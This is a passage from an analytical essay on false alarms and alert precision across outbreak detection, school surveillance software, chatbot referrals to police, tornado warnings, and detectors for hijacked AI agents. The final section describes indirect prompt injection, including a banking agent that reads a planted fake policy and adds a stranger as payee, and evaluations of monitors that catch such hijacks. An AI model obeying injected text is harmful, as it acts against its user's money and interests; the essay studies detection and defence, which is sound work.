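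The individual reports are slightly more encouraging. Three of the 11 concerned pneumonia of unknown cause, and Kpozehouen and colleagues singled out the patient from Xiangyang, who reached Wuhan about two weeks before the first official cases. They suggested that this patient might have belonged to an early cluster and called for further investigation. However, they had no test result linking the patient to COVID-19, and they picked out the report already knowing which province and illness mattered. They also did not divide the 12 reports from 2018 by cause, so it is impossible to say how often a rule such as "investigate every severe unexplained pneumonia" would have led to needless investigations.

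Another of the 11 reports could not have warned anyone in 2019, because it concerned a patient who may have fallen ill on 17 November but whom investigators identified only the following March. Kpozehouen and colleagues also found a web page from 26 December with a headline about a suspected new coronavirus. Its link no longer worked, and they took this and the general lack of reports in December as signs of censorship. If they are right, news scanning was weakest when official reporting failed, which is when its developers recommend using it.

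Reviews have not settled whether AI systems detect outbreaks earlier. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie, 2025) lists earlier detection among the main benefits reported by 67 studies. At least 20 of those studies are themselves reviews, so the paper covers far fewer than 67 independent tests.

### A pooled precision of 0.36

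A meta-analysis of 34 articles, *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026), gives a more direct estimate of false alarms. It puts the average precision of such systems at 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.66), with individual estimates ranging from 0.06 to 0.95. The average is based on fewer than ten estimates, mostly from clinics, hospitals and community volunteers. None comes from HealthMap, BlueDot or EPIWATCH.

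The figures that Zhang gives for the systems in this part of the analysis do not all measure the same thing:

| System | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message reporting, Yemen | 72% to 95% | Precision of disease alerts |
| Community volunteers, Ghana | 48.8% | Precision for priority diseases |
| Cluster detection, Netherlands | 25% | Precision for clusters in real time |
| Influenza clinics, Ghana | 7.4% | "Positive rate" for influenza |
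| Asylum centres, Austria | 6.4% | "Alert rate" for 13 syndromes |
| Community volunteers, Sierra Leone | 5.6% | Precision for Ebola cases |

A positive rate is normally the share of tested patients who have the virus, and an alert rate is how often a system raises an alert. Neither is precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. But Zhang describes the influenza clinics as a system with very low precision, and the pooled average rises to 0.43 without the Austrian study, so both rates appear to have been included in it.

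Even where the figures measure precision, they depend heavily on what counts as a true alert. Of 100 alerts from a hypothetical system, 70 might involve people who have the symptoms described, 20 might be laboratory-confirmed cases of the suspected disease, and five might be outbreaks that need a response. The precision is then 70%, 20% or 5%, depending on which count is used. Volunteers in Sierra Leone were looking for one rare disease, Ebola, so a person whose fever came from malaria would have been a false alert. Alerts from a system that covers many common diseases can be correct in far more ways.

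Differences in prevalence alone could produce the same spread in precision, even if the detectors were equally good. The meta-analysis also estimates an average sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 97% for sorting patients into syndromes. A detector with those error rates would have a precision of 0.06 if 0.3% of the cases it examined were real, and 0.95 if 47% were.

The confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average of a very mixed group. Individual systems vary much more, so the interval doesn't describe what a health department should expect from a new one. Removing one year of the Yemeni data lowers the average from 0.36 to 0.26. Weighting the studies by size, without allowing for differences between them, raises it to 0.87.

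Two details also raise doubts about how carefully the analysis was done. The methods section describes a third reviewer who helped resolve disagreements, but one person wrote the paper and extracted the data. An entry in the table of studies contains the words "Conversation History", which look like a leftover from a chatbot session.

The meta-analysis also reports that systems detected 91% of outbreaks on average. The figure was 30% for Ebola in Sierra Leone and 97% for international health threats. The 97% comes from a study of how well sources such as ProMED and a European bulletin served a Dutch early-warning committee. Zhang suggests that the high figure probably owes much to good international reporting and not only to the systems.

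### A hybrid system with 36 events

The best-looking recent results come from China. *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 83.3%, a precision of 76.9% and a median lead of 9.3 days over official confirmation. The system was tested on COVID-19 in the port city of Yantai and on severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (SFTS), a tick-borne viral disease, in two provinces.

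The system combines official bulletins with search activity, social media, travel, weather and virus genomes. It runs three kinds of model in parallel: a count-based CUSUM detector, a simulation of how infection spreads, and a neural network that learns patterns from recent data. The system converts each model's output into a probability and combines the probabilities in a logistic regression that gives more weight to models with a better record. It adds a bonus for statistical anomalies and raises an alert when the total passes a threshold.

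The percentages would fit as few as 12 events, of which the system caught ten while raising three false alerts. The actual numbers, which appear above a bar chart, are three times as large: 36 events, 30 caught, six missed and nine false alerts. That still leaves wide 95% intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method for proportions:

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
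| Sensitivity | 30 of 36 events | 83.3% | 68% to 92% |
| Precision | 30 of 39 alerts | 76.9% | 62% to 87% |

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume the events were independent. If several of the 36 events were waves of the same disease in the same province, the sample would contain less information than 36 separate outbreaks.

It is unclear what the 36 events were. A chart of the 30 that the system caught labels each one S or N without explanation and dates them from 2015 to 2024, while the SFTS forecasts in the same paper cover 2009 to 2015. One can't tell whether nine false alerts is a low number without knowing how many places and diseases the system was watching. That many would be a nuisance at most if they came from one city over ten years, but would keep a small team busy if they came within a month.

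The precision partly reflects how Zhang, Cui and colleagues chose the alert threshold, which had to give a precision of at least 70%. They set it using a rolling evaluation but do not say whether the 36 events were separate from those used to set the threshold. If they were not, one would expect a precision somewhat above 70%.

The reported lead time of 9.3 days has a similar problem, because random alerts could produce a figure close to it. An alert counted as correct only if it came in the 14 days before official confirmation, so alerts scattered at random through that window would have a median lead of seven days. The researchers merged alerts that fell in the same window into one detection. If they measured the lead from the earliest alert, two random alerts per window would give a median of almost ten days. The 9.3 days may reflect real predictive ability, but that figure alone isn't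 enough to rule out chance.

The paper also gives "forecast accuracy" of about 90% for SFTS and 92% for COVID-19. This is one minus the ratio of the average error to the gap between the highest and lowest counts. If a disease caused 120 cases in one month of the year and none in the others, a forecast of zero cases every month would score 92%.

The results don't compare the system with a simpler method, although it contains one, a count-based detector. Running that detector alone on the same 36 events would have shown how much the search data, simulations and neural network added. In *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, Adam, Osmaan and colleagues (2026) already repeat all three headline figures without the counts behind them, though they warn against assuming that the system would do as well elsewhere.

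### Ranking anomalies instead of raising alerts

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data from across the United States and checks up to five million data points a day. The standard alert methods it tried produced tens of thousands of alerts. Reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing charts by hand, often guided by what they had heard in the news.

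The group then built a system around the ranking algorithm that Delphi researchers published in 2024. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave up thresholds because a reviewer who opens ten uninteresting alerts can't tell whether the day is calm or the threshold is wrong. The new system scores every data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect and lists the most extreme first. Reviewers work down the list until it no longer seems worth continuing.

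Three reviewers used the system for three months while the developers added filters, summary maps and a display of how the data had been revised. The reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had with the old charts. They found up to 49 events per session, up from one or two. The full system was about five times as fast as an earlier prototype that showed only a ranked list. The ranked list alone would therefore account for roughly an elevenfold gain, and the better interface for the rest.

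The 54-fold gain was measured against browsing by hand, which the reviewers did after abandoning traditional alerts, though both papers on the system present it as an improvement over those alerts. The events they logged included both possible outbreaks and faults in the data, such as a state changing how it counts cases. Finding these faults is valuable because they can ruin a forecast, but a reviewer who logged 49 faults would appear as productive as one who logged 49 outbreaks.

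*Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) does not measure sensitivity. It acknowledges that events reviewers never saw were far more common than events they saw and misjudged. Nobody examined the rest of the ranked list, so the number of missed events is unknown. A reviewer could work 54 times as fast and still miss the same outbreaks as before if the algorithm ranks those outbreaks too low.

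When a system ranks items, the reviewer still sets a threshold each day by deciding when to stop reading. A reviewer might read the 60th item on a quiet day but ignore it on a day when the 59 above it are more dramatic. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues also mention that a few uninteresting rows may lead someone to stop too soon.

The evidence that reviewers judged events correctly is fairly limited. They changed none of their entries during the trial, but had changed at least three with the prototype. They may have made fewer mistakes or rechecked their work less often. However, a separate check found that the broader patterns they recorded, such as a rise in respiratory illness across several parts of Puerto Rico, matched notable public health events.

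Delphi could estimate what its reviewers miss by adding seeded events to the data and recording how many the reviewers reach.

### Symptoms that fit no category

Most of these systems need a rough definition of what to look for. Syndromic surveillance sorts emergency patients into categories such as respiratory or stomach illness, and its performance depends on whether a disease fits one. The 2026 review *Syndromic Surveillance* lists a study of emergency-department records in which sensitivity was 100% for seasonal influenza and 0% for seasonal adenovirus, another respiratory infection.

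A new threat may not fit any existing category. In March 2018, more than 90 people in five US states went to emergency departments with unexplained bleeding, which investigators traced to synthetic marijuana containing rat poison. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a threat that standard systems are poorly equipped to detect early.

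A few unusual cases can go unnoticed in a broad symptom category, and nobody creates a narrower category for them until after the outbreak. Suppose a city records an average of 100 patients a day in a broad category, with a standard deviation of 10. Six extra patients with bleeding gums would barely change the total. If bleeding gums had their own category, with one case expected every ten days, the probability of seeing six in a day by chance would be about one in a billion.

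Nobles, Lall and colleagues developed a method called the Multidimensional Semantic Scan, or MUSES, that creates categories as new data arrive. It analyzes the short notes triage nurses write about why each patient came in. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, first learns the usual complaints from past notes. It then looks in recent notes for new groups of words that the old topics don't explain. Finally, the method searches for places, age groups or times of day in which a new topic is unusually common. Health officials can mark each cluster of cases it finds as one to monitor or ignore in future.

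Searching so many combinations of words, places and age groups produces more chance alerts, as does running a detector on thousands of data series. Many real clusters are also irrelevant to a health department, such as several passengers from the same bus crash. Feedback from officials should remove some of these clusters, but it could also remove a later outbreak described in similar words.

Evaluation is difficult too, because a list of known outbreaks would contain mainly the kinds that people already look for. The researchers instead asked staff at New York City's health department to judge the clusters in a blinded evaluation. According to *Pre-Syndromic Surveillance*, a page by New York University's Machine Learning for Good Laboratory, which developed the method, MUSES found more events of interest than a leading alternative and produced fewer false positives. This is reasonable evidence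 about precision, since officials would have to respond to the alerts. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity, because officials can't judge a cluster that no method has shown them.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, built a language model that reads chest-scan reports and flags pneumonia of unknown cause. In data from 8,860 patients at a Beijing hospital, it had an AUROC of 0.986, a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 97.0%. But every "unknown" case, in both the training data and the test, was COVID-19. The model learned to recognise how radiologists describe that disease, so it might not flag a new virus that looks different on a scan.

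A better test would be to train the model without any COVID-19 cases and then check whether it flags them as unfamiliar. Precision also depends on prevalence. COVID-19 cases made up 11.1% of the patients, which at those error rates gives a precision of about 79%. In the first days of a new epidemic, when perhaps one pneumonia patient in 1,000 has the new disease, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

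## Alerts about suicide and violence in schools and chatbots

When an outbreak detector raises a false alarm, it mainly wastes an epidemiologist's time. Software that searches people's writing for signs of suicide or violence can also harm the person it flags, who may face questioning, a psychiatric examination or arrest. The people who choose the alert threshold rarely bear that harm.

### Monitoring pupils' accounts

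Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle can read a pupil's emails, documents, links and calendar entries, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Machine-learning software flags possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Gaggle says trained safety professionals check for false positives before it alerts the school, though a lawsuit by pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that outside contractors do this work. Alerts go to school officials and sometimes to the police.

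The companies keep their rates of false alerts private, so outsiders must rely on districts that track the results themselves. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press article, analyses records from Lawrence. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 false alarms came from homework. In one case, the school called in pupils from a photography class over suspected nudity, but their backup copies of the pictures showed none. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

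Precision in Lawrence was therefore a little over one-third, if every alert that officials took seriously counts as true. The district also says that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, and all of them were among those 1,200 alerts, the precision for imminent threats was between 2% and 8%. Both figures apply to the software and Gaggle's reviewers together. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many pupils in danger the software missed.

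Districts receive alerts at very different rates. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. The true rate of danger is unlikely to differ 80-fold between the two districts, so most of the gap probably comes from the software's settings and from which alerts each district counted.

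The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets authorities require a mental health evaluation for someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figures don't show how many of the 72 pupils were in danger, or how many benefited from being hospitalised. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

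In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents' lawsuit says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

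Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, replied that the school had not used the product for its intended purpose, which is to help schools step in before a problem reaches the police. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. In another state, the same false alert might have led to a conversation with a counsellor, so the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the rules schools must follow once they receive it.

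The evidence of benefit is mostly statements by school staff. Educators told Lurye that the technology has saved lives, and a counsellor in Vancouver said that even a minor alert was a chance to meet a pupil and build a relationship. According to the Vancouver investigation, the long-term effects on pupils' safety are unclear. A district could learn more by introducing the software to its schools in random order, but suicides are so rare that it would have to measure something more common, such as attempts.

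Monitoring also has drawbacks that do not depend on whether an alert is true. Newsday reports that journalists who made a records request received almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents by mistake, and that anyone with the link could have read them. The pupils who sued in Lawrence object to searches of everyone's work without suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

### Estimating how many chatbot users are at risk

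Chatbot companies face a similar problem with far more people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe what people write, and most of these users will presumably never attempt suicide.

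OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, three times the true share. Correcting the estimate requires the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and OpenAI published neither with its figures. It acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

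The reference standard is uncertain too. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they rated whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable. Predicting from a transcript whether a stranger will act on a suicidal thought is probably harder than rating a reply.

Some warning signs appear only when several conversations are read together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry worrying context from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In difficult test scenarios involving harm to others, safe replies increased by 52%. This figure measures how well the chatbot responded, not the share of dangerous users it identified. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and an error could make a later harmless conversation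 look suspicious.

### When a company tells parents or the police

OpenAI set out its rules for contacting people other than the user in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). In each case, automated systems flag a conversation and trained staff review it before OpenAI tells anyone outside the company.

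| Who hears | What triggers it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of a teenager with a linked account | Signs of acute distress | Parents can opt out and cannot read the conversations |
| A contact chosen by an adult user | A serious concern about self-harm | The user must opt in; the notice contains no chat details |
| Police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Staff first investigate further, using structured criteria |

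OpenAI aims to review alerts for trusted contacts in under an hour. It can refer a user to police even if the user has not mentioned all three of a target, a weapon and a time. The company says these criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may not discuss all of them with a chatbot.

In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose conversations about gun violence its automated system had flagged. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some investigators wanted to alert Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026). Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they thought the conversations were fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy. The company banned the account, but two days later the user logged in with another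 one, and similar conversations continued for months. On 10 February 2026, the user killed two relatives at home and six people at a local school.

OpenAI says that the activity did not meet its standard at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk, and that it would report the account under its current rules. The automated detector flagged the account, but the system failed later, when managers weighed the evidence and when nobody noticed the second account. If an evaluation scored only the automated flag, Tumbler Ridge would count as a success.

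The danger may also look more obvious in hindsight than it was. The newspaper found at least 39 conversations in which the user imagined mass shootings, but the records run well past the June decision. To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, adds that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police. OpenAI denies legal responsibility for the killings.

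OpenAI now refers more than 200 cases a quarter to law enforcement. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many referrals it made in earlier quarters, how many users it screened, or how many referrals led to charges. The precision of its referrals is therefore unknown. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates.

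OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that these referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation. The published facts don't establish whether he was about to kill his son or was held over a false alarm. Counting back from his release puts the arrest around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter the company was reporting on.

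Other companies disclose less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two police referrals within six weeks by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and found no published threshold for either.

### How likely must harm be?

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to raise an alert. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is really in danger or dangerous. C_false is the cost of an alert about someone who is neither, and C_miss is the cost of staying silent about someone who is. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, while silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

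(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. At that probability, there are 200 false alarms for every true alert, and those false alarms together do as much harm as one miss.

This standard applies to each alert separately, while precision is an average over all alerts. Lawrence's precision of about one-third looks very good, but a few hundred obvious cases can raise the average even if the weakest alerts, such as those about homework, fall far below 0.5%.

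The bigger difficulty is deciding what to include in C_false. A school that counts only its own staff's time will get a low figure. The table shows how the threshold changes when the school also counts harm to the flagged pupil. One unit is the staff time spent on a false alarm, a miss counts as 200 units, and the other values are illustrative.

| What a false alarm costs | C_false | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
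| Staff time only | 1 | 0.5% |
| Staff time, plus a frightening interview for the pupil | 10 | 4.8% |
| Staff time, plus an arrest or involuntary hospitalisation | 100 | 33% |

A single detector may therefore need several thresholds, one for each response. A 5% chance that a pupil is suicidal could justify a quiet talk with a counsellor but not a visit from the police. OpenAI's rules partly follow this pattern. The company alerts parents to signs of distress but tells the police only about imminent and credible threats. When it introduced the alerts for parents, it said it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent.

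C_miss should include only the harm that an alert would prevent. If a counsellor's visit averts one suicide in four, the cost ratio drops from 200 to 50 and the threshold rises to 2%. Hardly anyone has measured how often these interventions work, so choosing a ratio of 200 involves a guess about effectiveness as well as a moral judgment.

The rule can lead to extreme decisions when the feared event is both very rare and very bad. Suppose that one chatbot user in a million is planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of the planners but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among ten million users, it would flag nine planners and about 10,000 harmless people, so the chance that a flagged user is a planner is about 0.09%. If an attack is 200 times as bad as a needless police visit, then under the rule the company should not report the flagged users. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold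 falls to 0.01%, and under the rule the company should send the police to all of the roughly 10,000 flagged users.

Many people would reject that conclusion because they think it is unfair to impose such visits on 10,000 innocent people, whatever the total benefit. A practical objection is that the rule weighs each alert as though it were independent of the others, but police with 10,000 visits to make will do most of them badly. Human review reduces the problem by raising the probability that an alert is real before anyone calls the police. The reviewers' evidence would have to multiply the odds more than 500-fold to reach the 33% threshold in this example.

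Companies face different risks from those facing users and victims. Lawsuits such as British Columbia's make a miss more expensive for OpenAI, which gives it a reason to report more people. 정 notes that reporting is also legally risky, because giving conversations to investigators may violate privacy law, and that a company that screens conversations may face more liability than one that doesn't. A company that responded only to that incentive would stop screening conversations.

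### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

If false alarms lead people to disregard true ones, each false alarm does more harm than it first appears to. Suppose one false alarm in 100 causes staff to dismiss a later alert about a pupil in real danger. If a miss counts as 200 units of harm, this adds an average of 2 units to every false alarm. Where C_false was 1 unit because only staff time counted, it triples to 3, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

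Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on this "cry-wolf" effect, because about three-quarters of US warnings are issued without a tornado occurring, and that share varies from place to place. Researchers call this share the false-alarm ratio. It equals one minus precision and is different from the false-positive rate.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Warning lead time had an effect of about the same size. But the study did not measure how people responded to warnings, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways that the statistical controls did not cover.

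For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each warning about how they had responded. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The coefficient implies that the odds of acting were about 18% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio. But the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and 65% of respondents rated them 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency. If people don't notice false alarms, distrust of warnings seems unlikely to explain their behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result and noted that most earlier research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect.

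*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people took protective action, based on four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 58% expected to listen to future warnings more, although 38% expected to second-guess them.

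Imprecision does not seem to explain the null result from Lim and colleagues. At the pessimistic end of the 95% intervals, calculated from the published coefficients, a ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate would reduce the odds of acting by about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, well short of the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. The two studies covered different regions and defined protective action differently, and Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, so neither result clearly overrides the other.

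Tornado studies may also understate the effect of false alarms on professionals. Forecasters don't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, and many people feel relieved when no tornado comes. School officials and police officers investigate each alert, so they learn which ones were false and lose time on them. They are more like the plant operators in Axelsson's review, most of whom had stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, or the Michigan nurses whose complaints led the hospital to turn off its sepsis alerts. In Lawrence, almost two-thirds of the alerts were nonissues.

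Alerts can also change how pupils and chatbot users behave. Canca, a researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News, questions whether any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. Teenagers at risk could move to a private account or another chatbot, or tell no one. The monitor's sensitivity would then fall, but its operators would see fewer alerts and might conclude that fewer teenagers were in danger.

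## Detectors for hijacked AI agents

School software and chatbot companies check what people write for signs of danger. Companies that use AI agents also have to monitor the agents' actions, because text an agent reads during a task can make it act against its user.

An agent calls tools to do things such as search an inbox, look up a bank balance or send a payment. At each step, the language model picks a tool, fills in its arguments, such as an account number, and reads the result before choosing the next step. The model receives both the user's request and the tool's results as text, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. Anyone who can write an email, web page or calendar entry that the agent will read can therefore put instructions in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating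 indirect prompt injections*, warns that no single fix will solve it permanently.

In an example from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a user asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent checks the user's credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The lookup returns the fees along with a made-up security policy, and the agent responds by adding a stranger as a payee. A banking agent might legitimately use any of these tools, so a list of the tools it called would look normal.

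Nobody knows how common such hijacks are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found injected instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. In its experiments, models obeyed at most 8% of the time. At those rates, an agent that opened pages at random would obey an injection at most about once in 1.3 million pages. The real rate may differ because agents don't open pages at random and attackers can email injections to chosen targets.

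Intent is also hard to judge. When Google searched a web archive for known injection patterns, most matches were harmless, such as security articles about the attack. Legitimate companies write injections too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data as part of its anti-abuse measures and will stop doing so.

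### A test with rare attacks

None of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited varied the share of attacks in its test set, and six reported no test on data from another benchmark or source. Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own set of detectors for both weaknesses, using sessions from two benchmarks:

| Sessions | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 5,536 | 2,294 |
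| Ordinary harmless | 4,000 | 392 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 1,500 | None |
| Attack failed | 1,500 | 4,987 |

A language model wrote all the AgentDrift sessions. The AgentDojo sessions record five models working in simulated office, travel, banking and chat systems. The hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look suspicious, include one in which an email asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address.

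Abbasi and colleagues trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, which nobody had trained on either benchmark. For each action, AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and the model judges whether the new action serves an aim other than the user's. It leaves out the tools' results, so the model never reads the injected text. The researchers ran it once with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one.

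An evaluator who picks a threshold after seeing the test results can make a detector look better than it is. Abbasi and colleagues therefore set each trained detector's threshold in advance, at the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. For the monitor they kept Meta's rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong. The table gives the results on AgentDrift, with precision and alerts calculated for a 2% attack rate:

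| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined | The same features plus how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | The ten features plus the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
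| Text | Every word in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.00 | 15 |
| Monitor with Llama | The request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| Monitor with Claude | The request and the agent's actions | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

The combined detector would catch about 15 of the 20 hijacks in every 1,000 sessions and raise about 188 false alerts. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would drop to 0.004, or 250 alerts for every hijack found.

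The text detector's results look perfect, but the test included only 825 harmless sessions, so the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 0.4%. If the true rate were that high, the detector's precision would be only about 0.16 at an attack rate of one in 1,000. Its high score also had little to do with hijacking.

### Average precision at a chosen attack rate

Precision at one threshold says little about the rest of the ranking. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also report prevalence-weighted average precision. To calculate it, the evaluator lowers the threshold from the top score downwards. Whenever it reaches another hijacked session, the evaluator puts the current sensitivity and false-positive rate into Bayes' rule, together with a chosen attack rate, to get a precision. The final score is a weighted sum of these precisions:

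average precision = Σ (rise in sensitivity at this threshold × precision at this threshold)

Suppose a test has four hijacked and 100 harmless sessions. One hijacked session scores highest, and the other three score below 1, 5 and 20 harmless sessions, respectively.

| Hijacks caught | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
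| 1 | 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The AUROC is 0.935 at both attack rates, but the average precision halves at the lower rate because a few harmless sessions outrank some of the hijacks.

Weighting keeps every hijacked session in the calculation. An evaluator could instead discard hijacked sessions until they make up 2% of the test set, but with 825 harmless sessions that would leave about 17 hijacks. An earlier version of the study did something similar, and its 95% interval for the combined detector was about two and a half times as wide.

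At a 2% attack rate, average precision is 0.232 for the combined detector, 0.382 for the sequence detector, and about 0.02 for random guessing. The combined detector's average precision is higher than its precision of 0.076 because the average includes strict thresholds, which catch few hijacks but raise few false alerts. A security team that needs to catch most hijacks can't use those thresholds, so it still needs to know the precision at the threshold it will use.

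Weighting can't make up for a shortage of harmless sessions. With only 825 harmless sessions, a single false positive gives a false positive rate of 0.12%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, that rate would keep precision below 50% even if the detector caught every hijack. Abbasi and colleagues didn't calculate average precision for attack rates below 1% because of the size of their test set. Weighting also assumes that a change in the attack rate doesn't change what hijacked sessions or harmless sessions look like.

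### Which harmless sessions?

The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions, then

false-positive rate = (1 − h) × 11.8% + h × 38.7%

and precision at a 2% attack rate changes as follows:

| Hard negatives among harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 0.117 |
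| 5% | 13.1% | 0.107 |
| 27% (the test set) | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| All | 38.7% | 0.039 |

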